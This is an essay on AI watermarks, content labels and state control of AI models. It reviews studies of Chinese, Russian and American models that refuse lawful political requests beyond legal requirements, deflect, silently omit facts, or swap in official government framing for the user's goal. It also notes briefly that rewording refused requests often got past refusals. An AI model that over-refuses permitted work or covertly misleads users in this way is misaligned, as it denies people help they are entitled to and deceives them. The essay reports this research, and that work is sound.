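A watermark doesn't show who wrote a text or what they intended. Edwards compares it to a car's registration, since the registered keeper may not have been driving at the time of an accident. Edwards expects lawyers to argue over watermarks in cases about copyright and consumer deception, and doubts that judges without forensic training will easily decide what the marks prove.

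A watermark has an advantage over AI detection software such as Pangram, which has no key and looks for phrases that AI models tend to overuse. A person who naturally writes like Claude might trigger such software but would be unlikely to match Claude's key over several pages. But if the software wrongly flags a student's work, a negative watermark test can't prove that the student wrote it, because the text could have come from another model.

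### Who can check the marks

Most people still can't test a text for Claude's watermark, though Masnick writes as if AI's opponents already had a detector. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. By November, Anthropic offered its text detector only to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to businesses that need it to meet their own legal duties. This protects writers from accusations by strangers online, but it protects students less because schools can apply for access. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for files, and OpenAI has a public web page that checks content for its marks.

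In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability* (2026), Paul Friedl describes a "detection dilemma", in which wider access to a detector makes it easier to evade. This is a reason to keep text detectors private. Friedl also thinks it risky that the EU's Code of Practice calls for public detectors for images, audio and video, because determined deceivers have most to gain from realistic pictures and recordings. But a journalist at a small newspaper, or a voter with a suspicious video, gets little from a mark that only approved organisations can read.

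Existing public detectors often work badly. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and WITNESS examined 13 providers of AI tools, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although a new California law and the EU's rules had just taken effect. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator.

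Text detection was still poor when the EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson, whose proposal led to Claude's watermarking method, as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

### How many image generators mark their output

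The best count of marks on AI-generated images comes from before the EU's duty to mark AI output applied. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They searched the pictures, the documentation and any available code for marks.

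| Type of service | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App that uses another company's model | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Some of the 19 services marked only some of their pictures. Most of the 19 relied on metadata, and only eight used an invisible watermark. Nine services used visible labels, but five of them let users avoid the label by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Only four services (8% of all those studied) always applied one.

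These figures predate the duty, so they don't measure lawbreaking, and more companies have adopted marks since. They do show where enforcement will be difficult. Large companies with their own models mostly marked their pictures already, but many small apps built on somebody else's model did not. Even when a developer marked images in its own app, other apps that used its model often did not. Anyone could have made an unmarked picture with 31 of the 50 services without any technical skill.

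Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid visible labels, because many customers want pictures that don't look AI-made. Several large providers instead refused the request for a picture of Trump. Refusing prevents some deepfakes but also blocks satire that would have been lawful with a label.

### What readers do with a visible label

Even a perfect labelling system would reduce deception only if people reacted to the labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

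Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. But the labels had no significant effect on how much the message changed people's views, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they intended to share it. This fits the experiments with political chatbots, in which people knew they were talking to an AI and changed their minds anyway. The phrase "expert AI model" may have sounded reassuring, though, so a plain notice of AI origin could have a different effect.

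Other research found that labels do make people more doubtful. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited effects beyond that. In Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi's *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024), participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants were sceptical partly because they assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely.

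The results may differ because readers can judge an argument about college sports by its reasons, but have to rely on the source to judge a news headline. If so, a label matters most when readers can't check the content themselves.

A label that makes readers believe a post less is helpful only if the post is misleading. If 900 of 1,000 labelled posts were accurate and the label reduced belief in all of them equally, nine tenths of the lost belief would be in accurate posts. Such a label gives honest publishers a reason to avoid AI or hide that they used it, and it doesn't help readers tell true posts from false ones.

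Labels may also make unlabelled fakes more believable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people true and false headlines. When some of the false ones carried warnings, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have. In a second experiment, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The warnings marked headlines as disputed or false, which is stronger than marking them as AI-made, so AI labels could have a smaller effect.

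If AI labels do have this effect, better compliance by honest publishers could help people who post unlabelled deepfakes. Once most AI-made videos carry a notice, viewers have more reason to assume that a video without one is genuine. The EU's exemption for private individuals makes this more likely.

None of these experiments tested a realistic deepfake video, for which labels should be more useful. An argument for paying student athletes isn't wrong because AI wrote it, but knowing that AI made a recording of a candidate admitting to vote-buying removes the reason to believe that the candidate said it. The case for labels is therefore much stronger for realistic images, audio and video than for text, even though the text watermark caused most of the dispute in 2026.

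### Who gains and who pays

Readers and viewers gain most when a platform can recognise a mark and add a clear notice to a realistic fake. They gain little from a text watermark they can't check, unless a journalist or researcher with access uses it to trace a campaign. Labels can also harm them if they start to doubt accurate work because AI had some part in it.

A reliable mark can protect students who do their own work from having to compete with those who don't. But students who use permitted help have to trust their teachers to ask how they used it. People writing in a second language have more to lose than native speakers. If a German researcher has Claude translate her own paper into English, the translation may be strongly marked, while an English colleague with the same ideas doesn't need one.

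Claude's watermark won't identify a dissident who uses Claude to translate an account of police violence, but an official with a detector could use it to dismiss the account as machine-made, even if every fact in it is true. Other kinds of marks may be more dangerous. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) raises the question of whether marking rules could expose a documentary filmmaker who anonymously gives reporters genuine footage of corporate wrongdoing. Signed metadata might do this if it recorded where the footage came from and the filmmaker didn't know it was there.

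People who set out to deceive are least burdened by labels and watermarks, because they can use a service that doesn't mark its output. Edwards compares labelling duties to old spam-labelling laws, which honest senders obeyed and others ignored. Friedl therefore argues that large AI companies should also develop forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI in unmarked content. These are currently unreliable, but they are the only detectors that could catch someone who avoids marks altogether.

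Still, some deceivers are careless. Someone who uses a popular app to make a fake video of a riot, perhaps for money or as a joke, may post it without thinking about marks. A platform that detects the marks can then warn viewers without deciding whether the video's claim is true. This is probably the most useful role of marks against deception. How much harm they prevent depends on how many fakes come from careless people using mainstream tools, which none of these studies measured.

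## Do the controls stay confined to deception?

A model that blocked only deception would still answer an honest question about a dissident and help someone write an accurate leaflet. Researchers can test whether a model's controls are limited to deception by putting many such requests to many models. Much of this work concerns Chinese models, because China has unusually detailed rules on what a model may output. China's government never claimed to restrict only deception, so a model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is consistent with the government's stated aims. But the tests show how much a content rule blocks once developers have built it into a model, which any government considering such a rule needs to know.

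### Factual questions about China

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested nine models, four from Chinese developers and five from American ones, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The topics came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. A typical question was "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". None of the questions asked for anything false. Pan and Xu put the full list to each model in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Ernie Bot), in random order.

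| Model and test year | Developer's country | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan, 2023 | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM, 2023 | China | 10% |
| Llama 2 "uncensored", 2023 | United States | 3% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | United States | 2% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | United States | 1% |
| GPT-3.5, 2023, and GPT-4o, 2025 | United States | 0% |

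About 22% of DeepSeek's responses answered the question but got everything important wrong, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models' responses. Two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were within the American range.

One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another response questioned whether Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. A model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

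Whatever its cause, the answer about Liu misinforms the person who asked, which is what rules against misinformation are meant to prevent. It could be an ordinary mistake by a model with little information about him, but a single answer isn't enough to tell.

Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap in refusals. If Chinese-language training text were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have answered about as freely as the American ones when asked in English. The models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, or built for customers with other tastes, they should also have done badly on harmless topics. But the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.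 Their supplement shows that the Chinese models refused most often on democratic movements and ethnic issues, and seldom on China's leaders.

Even so, Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals, because they observed finished models and not the decisions behind them. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. This is consistent with the Measures having increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

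The refusals could also extend to subjects with no obvious political content. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

### The same request in two countries

A comparison between companies mixes the effect of the law with other differences between them, such as training data and budgets. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each model with itself. They gave 216 political requests, written as if by an ordinary citizen, to ten models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All the requests were for help with lawful, peaceful activities. Half were for help organising other people, for example for a petition, a boycott or a one-day strike, and half were for help with a task the citizen would do alone, such as writing an opinion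 piece.

The researchers set each request in Chinese cities, the cities of a foreign democracy and invented places, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
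| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the same request involved Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the citizen to official channels. General caution can't explain this difference, because it should apply equally to petitions anywhere. Preventing deception can't explain it either, since nobody asked Kimi to deceive anyone.

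However, all the real foreign countries in the comparison were democracies, so it can't show whether the Chinese models were protecting their own government or reacting to any country where protest is dangerous. Adding Russia or Iran would help distinguish these explanations.

The Chinese models also treated organising differently from opinion. These refusal rates are averages over all three kinds of place:

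| The citizen's position | Stating an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government's policy | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government's policy | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models therefore refused a citizen who wanted to organise a march *for* the government more often than one who wanted to criticise it alone. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. Requests for help with organising raised refusals mostly when the gathering was political. Asking for help to organise a charity event, rather than to write about one, raised refusals by only about 8 points.

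The models were less selective than the censors, refusing about 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. A failure to distinguish criticism from organising doesn't explain these refusals. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of the critical ones as involving no mobilisation. (The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify most of the requests about organising in China.) Liu and colleagues point out that refusing so broadly also harms the state, because rulers learn about corruption and failed policies from the criticism they tolerate.

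In Chinese, the difference between organising and opinion was almost the same as in English, but the gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to about 18, partly because the models deflected more. They gave heavily qualified help or steered the citizen elsewhere in 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese to about 32 points. Counting only open refusals therefore overstates how helpful the models were in Chinese.

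Another test in the same study gave a much weaker result. The researchers compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with non-political requests of similar severity. The difference between the Chinese models' refusal rate and that of the other four models was 18.4 points greater for the political requests. This was not statistically significant, because about a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least as large. The effect also disappeared when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out. So although the study is good evidence that Chinese models treat requests about China differently, it is poor evidence that they are stricter about politics in general. Rewording a refused request often got it accepted, and the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get round.

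American models also refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about foreign democracies (0%). The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* reports a similar pattern for other countries. When asked for political criticism, models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish people for criticising the authorities and 14% of requests about five countries that don't. The requests came from an internet address in Australia, where those countries' laws don't apply.

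According to the Oversight Board, the models often cited safety and legal risks, and they didn't express approval of the governments concerned. Such a warning can be useful to someone who plans to protest in a country that jails protesters. It makes much less sense as a reason to refuse to write criticism for someone in Sydney.

### Refusal, deflection and omission

Users who get a refusal at least know that they need to look elsewhere. Deflection is harder to notice, and an answer that leaves out the important part with no sign of the omission may look complete.

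Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured refusals and omissions. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Open refusals were rare, at 3.3% of about 156,000 answers. GigaChat and YandexGPT, both Russian, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other rich countries, though no American law required it to. So a model's refusals to discuss its own country's politicians aren't proof of state censorship.

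Omissions are harder to measure because somebody has to decide what an answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model's description left out a point that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a war crime accusation against a politician. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out by this measure. The evidence is thin, since the models agreed on a relevant point for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also short, and using mostly Western models as the standard may make non-Western ones look worse.

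Reframing goes further than omission, because the model puts the official version in place of the missing facts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for it in models that can describe pictures. They used photographs and questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Xinjiang. One response described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. In four successive generations of Qwen, open refusals became less common while answers that advanced the government's account became far more common:

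| Model | Open refusal | Official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found the same shift in one family of models. Over three generations, refusals fell from 25% to zero as steering towards the official narrative rose.

The direction of this change is more reliable than the exact percentages. Both studies used other AI models to grade the answers. Frank found that AI graders reported two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did. The graders that Yang and colleagues used missed more than half of the official framing that human experts identified, though the experts often disagreed about what counted. The four Qwen models also differ in size, and the last has a different design, so a change in policy may not be the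 only cause.

China's testing standard may have encouraged the change. It limits refusals but not slogans, so a developer can improve a model's score by training it to give the official line instead of refusing. Nobody has shown that this happened, and companies also have a commercial reason to reduce refusals, which annoy customers. If the standard did have this effect, some users got misleading answers because of a limit meant to protect them from overcautious models.

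An image generator's filter can react to a subject instead of to deception. *Generic visuality of war? (2025)* tested two generators on Russia's war against Ukraine. Kandinsky, a Russian model, blocked 49% of the requests, including some that used the Kremlin's own term, the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities. Midjourney, an American model, blocked none, and produced pictures of a Russian occupation of Kyiv and of NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities, neither of which happened. Midjourney would have been more useful to a propagandist, but also to someone illustrating an accurate history of the war.

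### Why the models hold back

Four causes could explain these results, and they can work together.

In China, the law is the most obvious explanation for political filtering. The best evidence is the regulator's own account of its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, which Pan and Xu quote. The regulator reported that 360 and another company had improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This directly links official pressure to political filtering, which tests of finished models can't do, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's behaviour the law explains.

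Companies may also restrict more than the law requires because they fear the consequences of a mistake. That would explain why Chinese models refuse to help with pro-government rallies, which pose little threat to the government, and perhaps why DeepSeek avoided a question about the Great Wall.

Western companies have been very cautious even without a state order. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes early research by the Future of Free Speech in which most of the chatbots tested refused more than 40% of requests on controversial subjects. They would also often argue one side of an issue but not the other.

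Training data could matter because a state that controls what people publish also affects what models learn. Russia can imprison people for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war, so Russian web pages on the subject lean towards the official view, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains. But missing information can't explain why a model describes how to organise a petition in Canada and refuses to do the same for China. The model might still have learned from its training data to avoid Chinese politics.

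General safety training teaches models to decline many kinds of risky requests, and some of this caution may carry over to politics. That is a plausible reason for the American models' refusals about China, where protest organisers can get into serious trouble. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the Oversight Board couldn't determine what caused its results. The Board suggested biases in the training data and companies' concern about liability as possible causes.

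A developer's nationality is not enough to predict what its model will do. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When prompted in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

For Chinese models, the most likely explanation is that the law makes some political answers risky for companies, so they make their models avoid more than the law requires. This fits the place comparison, the refusal of harmless criticism and the regulator's account, but it is still an inference. A stronger test would compare the versions of one model that a company offers in China and abroad, or examine the company's instructions to the people who grade the model's answers during training.

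If the explanation is right, governments will have trouble banning only a narrow kind of deceptive output. Even if the ban is worded precisely, the company decides how much permitted output to block to avoid breaking it.

### Do labels grow into limits on content?

China controlled political speech long before its 2019 rules on audio and video, which both required labels and banned fake news. Its history therefore doesn't support the warning, sometimes made by critics of labelling, that labels are a first step towards censorship.

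Most other countries also restricted content before they required labels. In the survey by Abbas and colleagues, labelling laws are mostly newer than punishments for false information, and South Korea banned realistic AI campaign material two years before its general labelling law took effect. Most labelling laws are too new to have led to anything, so this order doesn't prove that labels are harmless.

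India is the clearest case of controls expanding beyond deception. A draft that dealt mainly with synthetic media became rules that also shortened the removal deadline for every kind of unlawful content. A later draft would have made the ministry's advisories binding in practice.

Public concern about deepfakes helped the Indian government strengthen its existing power to order removals, but labels did not simply lead to censorship. Officials could already order removals before anyone proposed the labels, and the final labelling rules were narrower than the draft in some ways.

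China's campaigns against AI misuse have widened too. By 2026 the official targets included altered versions of classic literature, which need not deceive anyone.

The European Union's duty to label has not so far become a limit on political content, and the Commission's final guidelines confirmed the exemption for private individuals. But the duty has applied for only four months, and an earlier law presses large platforms to reduce the reach of some lawful posts. A disclosure law can also cause problems without being expanded, as the investigation of campaign flyers in Montana showed.

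How easily a control can spread depends on what companies must build to comply with it. Suppose a law requires image generators to block realistic fakes of election candidates. Each company develops software that recognises the candidates, hires people to review doubtful cases and appoints someone to deal with the regulator. A later government that wanted to block unflattering cartoons of ministers would only need to add them to the list of banned content. The companies would already have most of the software and staff needed to enforce the change, and users might never learn of it.

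Labelling software is less useful for this purpose because it doesn't need to identify what a picture shows to write "made with AI" into the file. But the label lets platforms treat AI-made posts differently from others, and if it can also be traced to the user, as it can in China, officials can use it to find a satirist. A labelling law that forbids such tracing is therefore much safer for critics of the government than one that requires it.

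Defenders of regulation can fairly reply that almost any government power could grow and that some have shrunk. India's IT ministry soon dropped its demand that companies get permission before releasing untested AI models, and Malaysia repealed its fake news law. A government determined to censor its critics doesn't need a labelling law as an excuse. But these reversals happened because companies or legislators could resist, so it seems worth asking what would make resistance easier.

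### Safeguards and their limits

A narrow definition gives officials less room to interpret a law in their own favour. A ban on sexual images of real people without their consent is fairly clear, and so is a ban on false statements about when and how to vote. "Fake news" and "harming the image of the nation" could mean almost anything. But even under a narrow definition, a company may still refuse far more than the law requires. To prevent this, the law would also have to penalise wrongful refusals, and count answers that deflect or repeat official slogans as refusals.

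Regulators or outside researchers could check for this using Liu and colleagues' method. Suppose an auditor writes 300 pairs of lawful requests that are identical except that one criticises the government and the other the opposition. If a model refuses or evades 45 of the first kind (15%) and 12 of the second (4%), the developer should explain the difference, even if every refusal sounded reasonable on its own. The test would miss a model that avoided all political criticism equally, so the auditor should also limit the overall refusal rate.

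Courts have stopped some expansions. Indian judges struck down the government's fact-check unit, and an American judge blocked California's election laws. For urgent cases, a law could let a platform hide a post at once but restore it unless a judge confirms the order within, say, 48 hours. Intimate images could stay hidden while the case continued, because leaving them up harms the victim far more than hiding them harms the person who posted them.

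Judges can do much less about what a model won't write, because somebody has to bring a case, and a user who gets an evasive answer rarely knows whether a law, a company policy or a gap in the training data was responsible. Minnesota's election law has survived partly because courts found that its challengers had no standing. Courts offer no protection in countries where judges can't rule against the government.

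If governments published their removal orders, the public could see how often officials target criticism instead of fakes. For AI models, a government could publish every category of request that developers must block and the questions it uses to test the models. The public could then quickly spot a political list, but not the restrictions a company adds because it guesses officials would like them. The Oversight Board has proposed that companies name the country and the law behind a restricted answer. This would help expose those added restrictions, because a company that could name no law would have to admit that it chose the restriction itself.

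An expiry date makes supporters of a law return to the legislature with evidence that the law worked. Expiry dates suit rules on synthetic media particularly well because the technology and the evidence of harm change quickly. They work best for labeling requirements and removal orders, which can stop on the day the law ends.

A restriction trained into a model can outlast the law that required it, because downloaded copies keep the restriction and a legislature that let the law lapse would have no practical way to recall them. The restriction can also pass to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* cites research in which the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models that developers had trained on its outputs.

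## Whose values does the model serve?

The last of the four premises behind state control is that a control does more good than harm to users, and whether that holds depends on who is judging. Suppose a government makes chatbots screen requests for help with petitions, and in one year the filter stops 20 petitions with forged signatures and 300 honest ones. Someone who cares about the petitioners counts 20 gains and 300 losses. A ministry that sees petitions as a threat to public order can count all 320 as gains. They agree on the facts but disagree about the alignment target, meaning whom the model should serve.

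### Four candidates

The user has the most obvious claim to be served, because the user makes the request, knows what it is for and is usually responsible for the result. But serving the user can mean several things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals that developers could give an AI system. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical case in which a resident of a town with a chemical plant asks a chatbot for a petition that will "shut the plant by Friday".

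| Goal | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Demand closure by Friday, exactly as she typed it |
| Expressed intentions | Write an urgent petition with a realistic deadline |
| Revealed preferences | Make it furious, because she usually shares furious posts |
| Informed preferences | Ask for a safety inspection, because the council has no power to close the plant |
| Interests | Warn her that her employer owns the plant |
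| Values | Help her, but leave out an accusation that would wrong somebody |

Gabriel finds problems with each of the first five. Following a request literally can defeat its purpose, and a clear intention can still be harmful. Behaviour reveals addictions and prejudices as well as wishes, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. Better information doesn't make a malicious person kind, and stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel prefers principles that leave people free to direct the AI within certain limits, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may do as they wish unless they harm others.

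People living under censorship can learn to want little. If few users ask a chatbot about politics, they may have learned not to ask, so a government can't treat their silence as consent.

The developer's claim is mostly practical. Somebody has to choose the training data and decide how the model handles ambiguous requests, and the developer knows the model best. The developer can also correct mistakes quickly, and customers who dislike its choices may be able to leave.

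A state can answer that companies serve their owners, while a legislature represents everybody, including people who never use a chatbot. A legislature can also stop companies from dropping safeguards to compete for customers. Gabriel accepts part of this argument. He thinks a society could align AI with its own principles of justice if those principles had the right kind of support, and that this could apply to societies that aren't liberal. But he denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people there use AI, and he would rule out some oppressive practices even where they are popular. A government that punishes critics, or has chatbots turn them away, also can't easily know how many people agree with it.

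The fourth candidate is the affected public, such as the plant's manager or a voter who receives a deepfake. These people never accepted the chatbot's terms of use, and they can't protect themselves by switching to another chatbot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of systems that pursued users' "engagement" and helped misinformation spread. But the public has no single opinion, so somebody, usually a government or a company, has to speak for it.

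Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true moral theory, because reasonable people would go on disagreeing about which theory is true. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) likewise argues that people need to choose principles collectively, so that some don't simply impose their views on others. On this approach, a state may help set limits, but it has to be able to justify them to the people they affect.

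### How a state can enter the conversation

A state can set an open limit, which the model or the service around it discloses to the user. It can set a hidden limit, so that the model evades the request or gives a weaker answer without explanation. Or it can replace the user's goal with its own, for instance by having the model promote an official view while appearing to help the user.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, gives examples of models stating an official view instead of answering. Four Chinese models received 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then turned to China's devotion to peaceful development under the Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi replaced the answer with official Chinese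 positions about a third of the time, and DeepSeek did so about a quarter of the time, regardless of the country.

The percentages are rough because Claude scored the answers, each question ran only once in each language, and the test used OpenRouter, a service whose hosts may add their own instructions. The test also can't show whether anyone intended the model to talk about China when the subject was Australia. A developer may have trained it to be careful about human rights in China and unintentionally produced a model that recites slogans about human rights in any country.

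### One petition under each kind of control

Suppose the resident now asks for something more modest, a petition for the council to publish the plant's last safety inspection.

Under an open limit, the model might write the petition but decline to add 200 invented signatures, citing the law against forging them. She loses nothing she was entitled to. But openness alone doesn't justify a limit. A ministerial order forbidding petitions about chemical plants would be wrong even if the model announced it.

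An open limit could be justified to her on these conditions:

1. It protects people from a harm that she could recognise as one, even if she dislikes the result.
2. It blocks only the harmful part of her request.
3. The notice identifies the law and the country.
4. She can challenge the limit before somebody independent of the officials who set it.
5. It applies only where the law applies.

Such a limit can be tested with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which Gabriel applies to AI and in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might be the petitioner, the manager or a councillor would probably accept the rule against forged signatures, since forgery could hurt any of them. That person would have little reason to accept a ban on the whole subject, because it protects the plant and the council at their neighbours' expense.

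Under a hidden limit, the model might write a bland petition that omits the plant's earlier failed inspection, or suggest that she call the council instead. She may collect fewer signatures and never learn why. Nobody can justify the limit to her while it stays hidden, because justifying it would require telling her it exists.

Governments can argue for some secrecy because explaining a filter helps people get round it. That is a good reason to hide how software detects requests for bomb instructions, but not to hide that a rule against them exists. A judge might also allow temporary secrecy during a criminal investigation. Neither reason applies to a petition about an inspection.

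If the state replaces her goal, the model might write a text thanking the council for its work on safety and urging residents to trust official channels. This is worse than a refusal because her neighbours would read the council's message under her name. It is hard to think of a condition that would make this acceptable. If she had agreed to promote the council's view, that would be her own goal, so the state would not have replaced it.

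A government can promote its view without doing this. The council can use its own chatbot to defend its record, as long as people know whose chatbot it is, and a service could show a clearly marked official statement beside the petition. In both cases she still gets the text she asked for.

### Nobody elected the developers either

Defenders of state control can reply that without government rules, users would be subject to company rules, which nobody voted for. This is largely true. Companies can change their policies overnight, and they often assess themselves. For example, Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, notes that Anthropic reports a score of 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation. A law that a parliament has debated and a court can strike down has a better claim to bind people than a private policy.

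But a company's rule applies only to its own products, while a state can bind every company at once and punish those that disobey. This difference shrinks when a few companies dominate the market, and it nearly disappears when a company adopts a rule because it fears what an official might do. The objection is a good reason to hold companies to the same conditions as governments, but not to let officials add hidden limits of their own. A law requiring developers to publish their models' rules would also be a state control, but one that would leave users better off.

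### People who never made a request

The opposite objection is that a model serving only its user will help that user hurt others. The resident could ask the model to put the manager's home address in the petition, or to accuse him of bribery without evidence. A model that followed only her wishes would do both. This objection is correct, and it supports much of the law on deepfakes, especially the rules on intimate images and impersonation.

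The difficult part is deciding what counts as harm to others. A petition that falsely accuses a manager of bribery deprives him of something he was entitled to, but one that accurately criticises a councillor does not, even if he is just as upset. "Social stability" is too broad an interest to serve as a limit, because almost any successful petition disturbs some existing arrangement. Gabriel adds that an action with a real benefit to society could still be wrong, such as scapegoating an innocent person to prevent violence. A model can therefore refuse to help forge evidence against officials without having to protect them from genuine evidence.

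### State media in the training data

A state can also influence models abroad without giving orders, because developers train them on web text that includes the state's media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six linked studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*.

The researchers started with Chinese news that the state had written or selected, including 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. More than 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%), about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3% to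 24% matched, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of them.

Commercial developers rarely reveal their training data, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included them.

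In the third study, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, extra training on Chinese text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model's output described China as a democracy, whereas the original model's output had described it as an autocracy.

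The next two studies looked at answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each prompt had been in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, and for other questions about half the time. With an AI judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that people had asked chatbots or posted on Chinese websites gave similar results.

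The researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

The Llama study provides the only direct causal evidence, and nobody knows how closely it resembles the way companies train their models. The comparison of countries shows a correlation, and people who write in a language may think well of their government for reasons unrelated to censorship. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their experiments shows what a commercial model would have said without state media. Still, the six results fit together well, and state media influence explains them better than any other single cause.

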